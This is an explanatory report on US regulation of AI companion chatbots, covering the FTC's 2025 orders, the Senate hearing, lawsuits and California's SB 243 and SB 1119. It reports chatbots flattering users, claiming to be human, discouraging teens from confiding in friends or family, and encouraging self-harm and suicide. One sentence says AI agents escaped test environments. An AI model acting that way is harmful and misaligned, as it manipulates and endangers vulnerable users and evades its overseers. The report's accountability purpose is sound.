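# Rebecca Ruiz's reporting and the regulation of AI companion chatbots

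## Who Rebecca Ruiz is and what she covers

Rebecca Ruiz is a senior reporter at Mashable, a US news site about technology and digital culture, and has written about mental health for well over a decade. Her current interests include how AI chatbots affect young people's well-being. US authorities have also taken up this subject since families began suing chatbot companies over harm to their children. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered companies to hand over information and the Senate held a hearing. California has passed a law, SB 243, and state attorneys general have also taken action. Much of this concerns companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship with a friend, confidant or partner. This account relies on interviews, event biographies and other people's descriptions of Ruiz's work, without access to her Mashable articles. Those sources show her interest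 in chatbots but don't include the findings of her chatbot reporting.

Ruiz studied at Sarah Lawrence College and at the journalism school of the University of California, Berkeley. She worked for Forbes, The American Prospect and NBC News Digital before joining Mashable. Her biography at Aspen Ideas, a festival of public talks, also lists work in The Atlantic, Slate, HuffPost and Aeon. Her more recent biography for CES, the technology trade show, describes her as "particularly interested in AI chatbots and youth well-being". It also mentions AI's potential role in mental health interventions, so her interest includes the technology's possible uses as well as its harms.

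The biography accompanied a session on youth mental health on 7 January 2026, sponsored by the American Psychological Association (APA). The programme, *Youth Mental Health*, lists Ruiz as a speaker with two psychologists, Linda Charmaraman of Wellesley College and Janine Jones of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and with Michael Robb, head of research at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. The APA aimed the session at product developers, founders and investors, and promised them examples of digital environments that support mental health. Charmaraman asked the large technology companies to make a pact to "go slower" so that they would have time to design for their most vulnerable users from the start (Wellesley Centers for Women, 2026). Ruiz had described the consequences of moving too fast a year and a half earlier, when she talked about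 her investigation of a platform called 7 Cups.

### The 7 Cups investigation

The psychologist Glen Moriarty founded 7 Cups in 2013. The platform offers free, anonymous chats with volunteer "listeners" who are not licensed therapists. It has separate areas for teenagers and adults, and it sells online therapy to adults. In an interview with Blum (2024), *How a Mashable senior reporter exposed hidden dangers*, Ruiz explained how she came to investigate the platform. The Association of Health Care Journalists published the interview in June 2024, shortly after Mashable ran her five stories.

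In October 2022, several companies pitched Ruiz similar services that let lonely or troubled people talk to a sympathetic stranger. She knew the work of peer support specialists, who combine their own experience of illness with specific training, and thought that platforms offering something close to it could be "really empowering". Her investigation began as what Mashable calls a utility, a piece that explains what a set of products offers and how they work. While looking for users to interview, she found complaints about 7 Cups on Reddit and Medium. She then learned from a University of California, Irvine report that California had ended a multimillion-dollar contract with 7 Cups without explanation.

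That contract became one story. Her editor suggested splitting the rest into one story on teen safety and another on the trolling, bullying and abuse that users could face on the platform. A further piece covered why online child exploitation is so hard to fight. Ruiz found sources through social media and through people who had been involved with 7 Cups, many of whom believed in its mission and were sad or frustrated at what they had seen. She left out a lot of material on the platforms' business models, which she thought would not suit Mashable's readers.

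The law firm C.A. Goldberg, whose founder Carrie Goldberg spoke to Ruiz for the series, has summarised some of the findings. In one case, a 42-year-old man posed as a 15-year-old boy, sexually exploited a 14-year-old girl and urged her to leave her family and join him in another state. Other users encouraged suicide. The firm has an interest in the subject because it sues technology companies on behalf of victims, but its summary agrees with what Ruiz told Blum. Goldberg complained that founders and investors seldom ask how people might abuse a product because they expect legal immunity. She was referring to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that platforms invoke when someone sues them over what their users do.

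Ruiz tested the checks on 7 Cups herself, making so many fake accounts, some as a minor and some as an adult, that she lost count. She could not do this on most competing platforms because they charged for access. She explained that a free service lets anybody in, and that companies under pressure to grow have a reason to check less. They want contracts with employers, employee assistance programmes and insurers, which look for a very large number of users, and every identity or age check puts some people off joining.

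The fake accounts are direct evidence that the checks were weak. It is reasonable to infer that pressure to grow contributed to this, but the comparison with paid platforms can't separate the effect of charging from the effect of competing for users, because requiring a payment card screens out some impostors whatever a company's ambitions are. The incentive Ruiz describes isn't specific to mental health support, though, and chatbots raise the same question of who is really under 18.

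She did not dismiss the platforms, telling Blum that good, affordable care is hard to find and that not everybody needs or wants therapy. But suicide prevention is one of her areas of expertise, and when she learned that users had told vulnerable people to end their lives, she concluded that bad actors could turn such platforms into something that probably does more damage than good. "No matter how noble the intentions are, it's still the internet," she said. She thought that the Food and Drug Administration might regulate the field more closely, and that without rigorous regulation there were few ways other than journalism to hold the platforms accountable. She said this more than a year before the FTC's orders and the Senate hearing.

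Ruiz kept following the company, and in April 2025 she reported that therapists had found themselves listed in the 7 Cups therapist directory without having agreed. She discussed the story on a podcast for clinicians with Lauren Krouse, a journalist who had looked into the same practice for Everyday Health. According to the podcast's page, Growing Self's *Fake Therapy*, Ruiz described therapists who complained to 7 Cups and got no answer or a generic excuse.

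### What a companion chatbot is

On 7 Cups, the danger came from other people who lied about who they were or set out to hurt someone. A companion chatbot's replies come from the company's own software rather than a stranger, so the concern is how the company has designed that software.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, describe AI companions as conversational systems meant to sustain a social relationship over time through personalisation, memory and emotionally responsive language. Users confide in a companion, trust it and grow attached to it, whereas an exchange with a task assistant can end once it has helped with an essay or a piece of code. *Teens, Tech, and Talk*, a study of Snapchat's My AI chatbot, similarly uses the term "social AI" only for systems that developers build mainly to meet social needs.

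Other researchers define AI companions by how people use them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compares how parents and teenagers on Reddit talk about AI companions, includes general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT alongside dedicated apps such as Character.AI, because people often use them as companions. The choice of definition greatly affects estimates of how many teenagers have an AI companion. It also matters in law, and SB 243 has its own definition, which is narrower than everyday usage.

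Wording alone can make the same software more or less companionable. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents read two imaginary conversations in which a chatbot helps a student whose group has ignored their ideas. One chatbot answers like a friend: "I totally get why you'd feel upset." The other reminds the student that AI does not experience feelings, then gives similar support in a cooler tone. The friendly style appealed to adolescents, especially the socially and emotionally vulnerable.

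Critics mention flattery more than any other design feature. Researchers call it sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and praise them. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) links it to companies' need to keep people using the product for as long as possible. It also describes "love bombing", in which a chatbot professes love and sends message after message. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, points to smaller features with the same effect, such as replies that end in a follow-up question and a memory that brings back sensitive topics from earlier conversations.

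Agreement does most harm when a user proposes something dangerous. A small pilot study from August 2025, *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, put six highly problematic proposals from fictional teenagers to ten chatbots. The two companion chatbots endorsed 7 of 12 proposals (58%), while the eight that played the part of a therapist endorsed 12 of 48 (25%). All ten responded immediately to explicit talk of suicide or violence, so the failures involved less direct statements. Two companions are too few to represent all such products, but the gap is consistent with the worry about flattery.

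Another concern is chatbots that claim to be human. Many proposed laws would require a chatbot to remind users at intervals that it is not a person, but knowing this may not prevent emotional attachment. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to be by teenagers, and found that some users who knew their companion was artificial still felt guilt, obligation and grief over it. Users also described comfort, a chance to explore who they were and practice for difficult conversations. The study cannot show how common these experiences are, because the researchers searched for posts with signs of attachment and overuse, and used a language model to guess which posts came from teenagers.

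A companion is also available at any hour, for as long as the user wants to talk, which helps someone who has nobody else to talk to. Brookings fears that teenagers will come to prefer these "non-messy" relationships before they have had much experience of other kinds. Knox and colleagues add that human relationships change or end as people move away, grow up or die, whereas a chatbot can go on indefinitely. They note that some users of the companion app Replika have reported guilt at the thought of abandoning theirs. They present the links from such traits to harm as hypotheses for others to test.

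### Common Sense Media's tests and survey

The best-known tests of these products come from Common Sense Media, which worked with Stanford School of Medicine's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation. *AI Companions Decoded*, published on 30 April 2025, covers Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and others. Testers got past the age gates easily, and past Character.AI's extra protections for teenagers. They got sexual role-play and dangerous advice from the chatbots with little effort. The chatbots' replies routinely included claims to be real and to have emotions, despite disclaimers. When a tester mentioned that friends were worried about their chatbot use, the replies discouraged the tester from listening to those friends, according to the fuller write-up in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Social AI Companions*.

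Common Sense Media rated the whole category of social AI companions "Unacceptable" for minors. It recommended that nobody under 18 use them and that developers adopt age assurance (any method of establishing whether a user is a minor) stronger than asking users their age. The testers were looking for failures, so their results show what the products could produce in early 2025 but not how often an ordinary teenager would encounter such output. The organisation also campaigns on the issue and was supporting bills in California and New York when it released the assessment.

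Common Sense Media's survey of teenagers followed on 16 July. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) gives its most quoted figure, that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once. According to the California School Boards Association's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, 52% did so at least a few times a month and 13% daily. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned 1,060 teenagers between 30 April and 14 May 2025. Of these, 719 came from a probability-based panel and 341 from a panel without random selection, according to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025). Weighting can correct the second group for known differences such as age, but not for everything that leads a family to sign up for surveys.

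The survey's definition is a bigger problem than its sample. It described AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) pointed out that this could include ChatGPT and Claude as well as Character.AI and Replika, so the 72% doesn't measure how many teenagers have an artificial friend. About a third had used a companion for social purposes, including role-play, romance, emotional support, friendship and conversation practice. It is harder to dismiss the result that 31% found these conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends. But 80% of users spent more time with their real friends, and half of teenagers distrusted the advice they got.

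Pew Research Center (2026) asked about chatbots in general and found lower figures for personal use. It surveyed teenagers of the same ages in September and October 2025, and 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. According to Courthouse News, the sample was 1,458 teenagers, of whom 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily. Pew asked about each use separately, which probably explains part of the gap between its figures and the third of teenagers in Common Sense Media's broad "social" category.

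In March 2026, the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for Common Sense Media (2026). Two-thirds (67%) had used an AI chatbot. Among those who used AI of any kind, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly a third of all the children surveyed. A quarter of that group sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. Of daily users, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media acknowledges that lonely children may seek out AI, or that heavy use may crowd out healthier ways of coping; a survey taken at one point in time can't show which explanation is right.

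The use of AI for mental health support seems to be growing. Science News Explores' *What to know about using AI chatbots for therapy* cites a survey in which nearly one in five people aged 12 to 21 had turned to AI for such support, up from one in eight a couple of years earlier.

The newest figures, from October 2026, cover children under 13, the minimum age for the most popular chatbots. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that, in a national survey of 1,211 young people, nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds and more than a third of 9-year-olds have used an AI chatbot or companion. By age 13, nearly three-quarters have used one, Chatterjee (2026) reported for NPR in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*.

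## The FTC's orders and the Senate hearing of September 2025

Surveys of children's chatbot use depend on what children remember and choose to report, while the companies have records of who uses their chatbots and for how long. On 11 September 2025, the FTC announced orders requiring seven of them to hand over such information. Five days later, three parents told a Senate subcommittee that chatbots had caused the death or severe illness of their sons.

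### How a 6(b) order works

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission demand written answers and documents from companies for wide-ranging studies that, according to the FTC's announcement, "do not have a specific law enforcement purpose". A 6(b) order therefore contains no accusation, but a company that fails to file a report, or files a false one, risks penalties under federal law. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days from receiving the order to file a report, sworn by the official who prepared it or supervised the work. Within 14 days, the company had to tell FTC staff which questions it could not fully answer and who held the missing information.

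The seven recipients were Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. Meta owns Instagram, but the FTC told companies not to seek information from separately incorporated subsidiaries, which is probably why Instagram received its own order. The makers of Replika and Nomi, two of the companion apps that Common Sense Media had tested, did not receive orders.

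The order defines an AI companion as a program that uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment. This definition includes general-purpose assistants. A definition limited to products built for companionship might have let OpenAI leave ChatGPT out of its answers.

### What the FTC asked

The order has 23 numbered demands, many with long lists of sub-questions, and most cover the period since January 2022. Each company had to give monthly revenue and profit for every companion product, with revenue broken down by users' age group. It also had to disclose any link it had drawn between its income and the time people spent on the product, and describe features likely to make chats longer or more frequent. Critics such as Brookings had inferred from the products' behaviour that companies design them to hold users'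 attention. The FTC also demanded internal plans and investor presentations, which would be much more direct evidence.

The FTC also asked about characters, the personas that a chatbot adopts. It asked each company to list the 100 most popular in each age group and to explain how it decides to offer or withdraw one. It also asked how companies review both their own characters and those that users create.

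Companies had to describe their safety testing before and after release, the harms they found and the job titles of the people who approved each version. They also had to list the safeguards they considered and explain why they rejected any. These answers could be important if the FTC later suspects a company of breaking the law, because they would show what the company knew about a risk and which remedies it turned down. A separate demand covered sexual conversations with minors, including how companies decided whether to allow them and how common they were.

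The questions about age limits required companies to list every method of age assurance they had used or considered, give their reasons for rejecting any, and explain what happens when a user's messages suggest that the user is a child. Companies also had to report how many minutes a day people in each age group spend on the product, with separate figures for the median user and for the heaviest users, whose use an average would hide.

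The last main topic is what companies do with conversations. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information*, which authorised the orders, describes the concern that children may confide in a chatbot that communicates like a trusted friend, and that the company may then sell what they disclose. In the order, the FTC asks what personal information companies collect or infer from chats, how long they keep it, and who can see or buy it.

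The public may never see most of these answers. The FTC reports confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so a published study could describe the industry's practices without revealing which company rejected which safeguard.

### The commissioners' reasons and what followed

The Commission voted 3–0 to issue the orders. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, presented the study as a way to protect children while keeping the United States ahead in AI. Holyoak (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, wrote that she had encouraged the Commission to do such a study. She was concerned about reports of alarming exchanges with young users, and reports that employees might have warned their companies about releasing companions without enough protection. She expected the results to inform the public, lawmakers and the FTC's enforcement work.

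Meador (2025) was more explicit about enforcement in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*. He called chatbots "products like any other" and wrote that companies offering them must comply with consumer protection law. If the facts pointed to violations, he wrote, the FTC could open targeted law enforcement inquiries and should not hesitate to act. He favored starting with a study because, he acknowledged, nobody yet knew whether and why the most advanced models behaved as families alleged.

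The FTC can choose to bring a case based on a 6(b) study. If the companies received their orders around the date of the announcement, their answers were due in late October 2025, although the FTC invited them to negotiate narrower questions with its staff. The FTC does not appear to have published a report from this study, or brought a case based on it, by December 2026.

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed a separate investigation, easily confused with this one, into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. It had opened that investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. Two weeks after confirming the investigation, the FTC subpoenaed the two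 companies for information about potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

Unlike the 6(b) study, the FTC's 2026 investigation is an inquiry into possible lawbreaking. It also has a different subject and different targets. OpenAI is involved in both, but Anthropic received no 6(b) order in 2025. FTC staff may have learned something useful from OpenAI's earlier answers, but the agency has declined to comment further on the investigation, and no public evidence shows that the 6(b) study led to it.

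### The hearing of 16 September 2025

The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism called its hearing "Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots". Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired it, and Dick Durbin of Illinois was the senior Democrat. Five witnesses testified under oath, including three parents, two of whom had lost a child. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) provides a lightly edited record of their testimony.

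Megan Garcia, a lawyer, spoke about her son Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14 after months of conversations on Character.AI. She testified that its chatbots engaged him in sexual role-play and posed as romantic partners and as a licensed psychotherapist. She said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it wasn't human or that he should talk to a person. Garcia had sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in autumn 2024. She told the senators that the company was withholding her son's final messages from her as confidential trade secrets, although her lawyers had reviewed them.

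Matthew Raine's son Adam was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents had thought ChatGPT was a study tool, and found his conversations with it on his phone after his death. Raine said ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to "suicide coach", and discouraged Adam from letting his family see how much danger he was in. By his account, it mentioned suicide 1,275 times over six months, six times as often as Adam did. He also accused OpenAI of compressing months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week to beat its competitors.

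The third parent, a mother from East Texas who appeared as "Jane Doe", had never spoken publicly about her case before the hearing. Her teenage son, who has autism, began using Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's app store rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. Within months he was having daily panic attacks, withdrawing from his family and harming himself. Doe said the chatbots had encouraged the self-harm, exposed him to sexual content and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. At the time of the hearing, he was living in a residential treatment centre under constant monitoring. Because the family had used parental controls and screen-time limits and had kept him off social media, Hawley stressed that careful parenting had not been enough.

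Doe had also sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. She said Character.AI forced the family into arbitration, a private alternative to court, by relying on terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15. Those terms capped the company's liability at $100. Several senators called this an offer of $100, and Doe agreed when Hawley described it that way, but in her opening statement she described it as a limit in the contract.

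Robbie Torney, who runs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, described the organisation's tests, focusing on Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. Parents could not switch it off. When testers using teenage accounts made obvious references to suicide, the assistant gave appropriate help in only about one conversation in five. It also brought up suicide and disordered eating again, unprompted, in later conversations. Torney said that, within Meta, only the crisis communications team had responded to these findings.

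He was less careful with Common Sense Media's survey. He told the senators that three in four teenagers "are already using AI companions", but that figure included teenagers who had tried one only once. In reply to Durbin, he widened the group to "three in four children".

Mitch Prinstein, the APA's chief of psychology strategy and integration, explained why adolescents might be especially vulnerable. Puberty makes the brain highly sensitive to praise before the capacity for self-restraint has matured, so teenagers find it very hard to stop using a chatbot that agrees with almost everything they say. Time with a chatbot also replaces practice with real people, including the small conflicts that teach teenagers empathy and compromise. He cited research that links the quality of adolescent friendships to health, income and mortality 40 years later. That research is about human relationships,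 and it is not yet known whether chatbots damage them enough to have such effects. Prinstein said that the long-term effects of AI needed much more research.

The parents' testimony has a similar limit. They had read conversations their sons left behind, which are good evidence of what a chatbot produced but not enough by themselves to establish what would have happened without it. The companies did not attend, so nobody at the hearing presented their side. Hawley said he had asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to come or send a representative, and had invited other companies too. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, read her office phone number aloud for Zuckerberg and raised the possibility of a subpoena.

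### What the witnesses asked for

Doe, Garcia and Torney all wanted companies to test chatbots for safety before children could use them. Doe also wanted certification by an independent body, Garcia wanted Congress to make companies release their internal research, and Torney wanted public reporting of failures.

Garcia and Torney would go further and bar minors from companion chatbots, with proper age checks to enforce the limit. Raine questioned why young people needed AI companionship at all, but he pointed out that an age limit would not help a 20-year-old in his son's position. He called parental controls the bare minimum and said that a chatbot should never discuss self-harm or suicide with a minor. His most immediate demand was that OpenAI guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o.

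Prinstein asked for frequent reminders that a chatbot is not human, a ban on chatbots presenting themselves as psychologists or therapists, and a ban on selling children's data. He also asked for legal protection against sexual deepfakes, which are fake images made from photographs of real people.

Doe asked Congress to preserve families' right to sue in open court, while Torney and Prinstein wanted the law to settle who is liable when AI causes harm. The senators were most enthusiastic about these proposals. Durbin promoted his AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies in federal court over harm from their systems. Hawley had his own bill to let victims and their parents sue, and he argued that the companies would not change until they had to answer to a jury.

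Companies can defend against such lawsuits by arguing that a chatbot is a service and so falls outside product liability law, or that the First Amendment protects its output as speech. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, answered the first argument by comparing a chatbot to a car with defective brakes. Prinstein replied to the second that the harm comes from how companies program chatbots to keep users engaged and pass for human, rather than from the content of any message. That distinction is harder to draw in practice, because chatbots do both through the messages they generate.

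Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked whether anyone supported stopping the states from regulating AI, as some senators had proposed. No witness did. Torney had already asked Congress to protect the states' right to make their own policies.

### The companies' replies and the families' lawsuits

On the morning of the hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a post on teenage safety, freedom and privacy, promising a system to estimate users' ages and stricter rules for those under 18. Hawley noted the timing and told the hearing that the companies could not be trusted. OpenAI had made earlier promises on 26 August, the day the Raines sued it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes a company post about better blocking of harmful content and easier access to emergency services. Raine dismissed these as "thin promises".

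The Raines' suit, in San Francisco Superior Court, claims wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. OpenAI answered the suit on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it argued that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it.

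The first of those facts doesn't settle the argument in OpenAI's favour. Klobuchar had told the hearing that ChatGPT referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times, and that the harmful conversation continued when he ignored the referrals. If so, the system detected the danger at least some of the time, and the dispute is over what OpenAI should have designed it to do next. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are a harder problem for the family, which has to prove that the chatbot contributed to his death.

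Raine's case is now one of many. On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination of 13 suits against OpenAI, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination lets one judge manage similar cases from different California counties. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) gave the number as 12 and reported that the suits would be on hold until a trial judge took over.

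By late July there were about two dozen suits. Plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, in litigation that could last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, who were also suing Microsoft (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). Tech Justice Law, which also represents the Raines, filed four more suits with other lawyers on 14 October and expected those suits to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Schulman approved the lead lawyers only in August, so a verdict on the Raines' claims is probably a long way off.

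Garcia's case seems to have ended without one. KSTE's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) mentions a mediated settlement with the family of a teenager whose suicide had led to lawsuits against the company. That description fits Garcia's suit, though a brief radio-station report is weak evidence. Character.AI attributed its bankruptcy partly to "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

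Garcia told the Senate that the court in her case had so far rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's messages. A settlement would leave other courts to decide that question and what caused her son's death.

### The bills in Congress

Hawley and Blumenthal took up the demand that Garcia and Torney made at the hearing when they introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The bill as introduced would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and forbid them to provide AI companions to minors. It reached a committee markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it, on 30 April 2026.

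Other bills since the hearing include the CHATBOT Act and two bipartisan proposals from the summer of 2026. In June John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control. It responds to concern about children who rely on chatbots for emotional support and companionship, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A month later Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, proposed a bill that would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

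The Kim–Husted approach regulates how companions treat children, apparently on the assumption that children will go on using them. The GUARD Act would bar children from companions, so its success would depend much more on reliable age checks. Neither approach would fully address Raine's objection about young adults.

The two chambers also disagree about online child safety more generally. On 29 June 2026 the House passed a bipartisan package by a large majority, but its differences from the Senate's versions left its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, covering addictive design and AI chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears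 Panel*.

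## California's companion chatbot law, SB 243

California legislated before Congress did. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, four weeks after the Senate hearing, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is not human if users might think otherwise, prepare for conversations about suicide, and take extra precautions with users they know are minors. In September 2026 Newsom signed a second, much more detailed law, which replaces the precautions for minors in 2027.

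### What the law requires

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what the chatbot can do rather than its intended purpose. In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) therefore expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as dedicated companion apps.

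The law excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, internal research or technical assistance. It also excludes video game characters that can't discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or anything else unrelated to the game. Finally, it excludes voice assistants in stand-alone speakers if they don't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response.

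An operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California, so a company based elsewhere can be one. The law has no exemption for small operators.

If a reasonable person would mistake a companion chatbot for a human, SB 243 requires its operator to give a clear and conspicuous notice that the chatbot is artificial. Operators must also tell all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

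The operator may not let a chatbot talk to anyone, adult or child, without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website.

For users it knows to be minors, an operator has three further duties:

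- It must disclose that they are interacting with AI.
- At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, it must by default remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
- It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images or directly telling a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

From 1 July 2027, operators must also report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. They must state how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts, without including personal information about users. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because a high figure could mean that many users were in distress or that the company was good at detecting it. The figure also doesn't measure how many messages the system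 missed.

SB 243 names no agency to enforce these duties. It creates a private right of action, so anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for a court order, lawyers' fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The $1,000 minimum is useful to families because it is hard to put a dollar value on a missing reminder. The law doesn't say how to count violations, but if a court treated missed reminders on 30 evenings as 30 violations, the damages would be at least $30,000. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this provision has drawn attention because it could lead to large claims.

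### An evening on a companion app

If a 15-year-old in California opens a companion app in December 2026, SB 243 requires the operator to tell her that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. The operator can then let her in, and the law doesn't require her parents' consent.

The operator's other duties to her depend on whether it knows her age. If she enters her real date of birth, it presumably does. If she claims to be 19, the extra duties don't apply unless the operator learns the truth some other way, and the law neither requires it to check nor defines what counts as knowing. If she mentioned her ninth-grade homework to the chatbot, her family's lawyer could argue that the operator knew she was a minor, and the operator could reply that nobody at the company had read the message. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), a study of age checks on chatbots, describes a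 similar weakness in companies' own policies, which typically prohibit children but depend on actual knowledge of a user's age.

If she told the truth, the operator discloses that she is talking to AI. The chatbot can still tell her that it loves her and that nobody else understands her so well, because SB 243 doesn't restrict that kind of talk. The law's rule on sexual content covers images and direct encouragement, so a written sexual role-play between fictional characters may fall outside it.

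The reminder to take a break is due at ten o'clock, but she can dismiss it and carry on. It isn't clear whether stopping for dinner would have restarted the three hours. The words "by default" also suggest that an operator may let her turn the reminder off.

If a user writes that she wants to die, the operator must refer her to a crisis service, whether or not it knows her age. It doesn't have to tell her parents or bring in a human. According to OpenAI, Adam Raine received many such referrals, so referrals may do little for some of the users at greatest risk. The operator's protocol must also aim to prevent harmful replies, but SB 243 sets no standard for how well it has to work.

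### How the bill passed

Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator, drafted SB 243 with the support of advocates including Megan Garcia, according to LexBlog. Padilla and Senator Josh Becker were the lead sponsors, and five other Democrats also sponsored the bill.

An early draft, as reproduced by LegiPlex, would have required operators to undergo regular third-party audits and report how often they detected suicidal thoughts among users. Under the final law, operators will instead report how many referrals they made. The law doesn't require audits, so the public has to rely on a company's own description of its protocol.

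The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 1 on 10 September 2025, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 33 to 3 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025).

The legislature also sent Newsom a stricter bill, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Bloomberg Law's *Children Safety Restrictions on AI Chatbots Passed in California* (2025) describes it as a prohibition on companion chatbots. Newsom vetoed it. According to StateScoop, he was concerned that its broad restrictions could effectively ban minors from using conversational AI tools, a wider group of products than companion chatbots.

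### Adam's Law

Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks worked together on the next bill, SB 1119, which they named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 as one of 13 bills to protect children online. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI, which Adam's parents are suing, supported the bill.

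Adam's Law addresses the question of age that SB 243 left open by requiring operators either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong explain that apps will mostly rely on another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, under which a phone's operating system collects the user's age at setup and sends apps an age bracket. A company that receives this signal counts as knowing the user's age range. Without a usable signal, as on a website, operators will have to follow rules that the state attorney general is writing for social media. The proposed rules would allow methods such as facial age estimation or government identification, but not a user's own statement.

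After 1 July 2027, *SB 1119* (full text on GovBuddy, 2026) would by default stop the chatbot from drawing on the 15-year-old's earlier conversations and the app from sending her push notifications. Her session would end after one hour, and she could spend no more than two hours a day on the operator's chatbots. Only a parent could change these settings. The operator would also have to take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from expressing romantic interest, flattering her excessively, claiming to be human or conscious, or encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support. The bill addresses many of the features that researchers and Common Sense Media had criticised.

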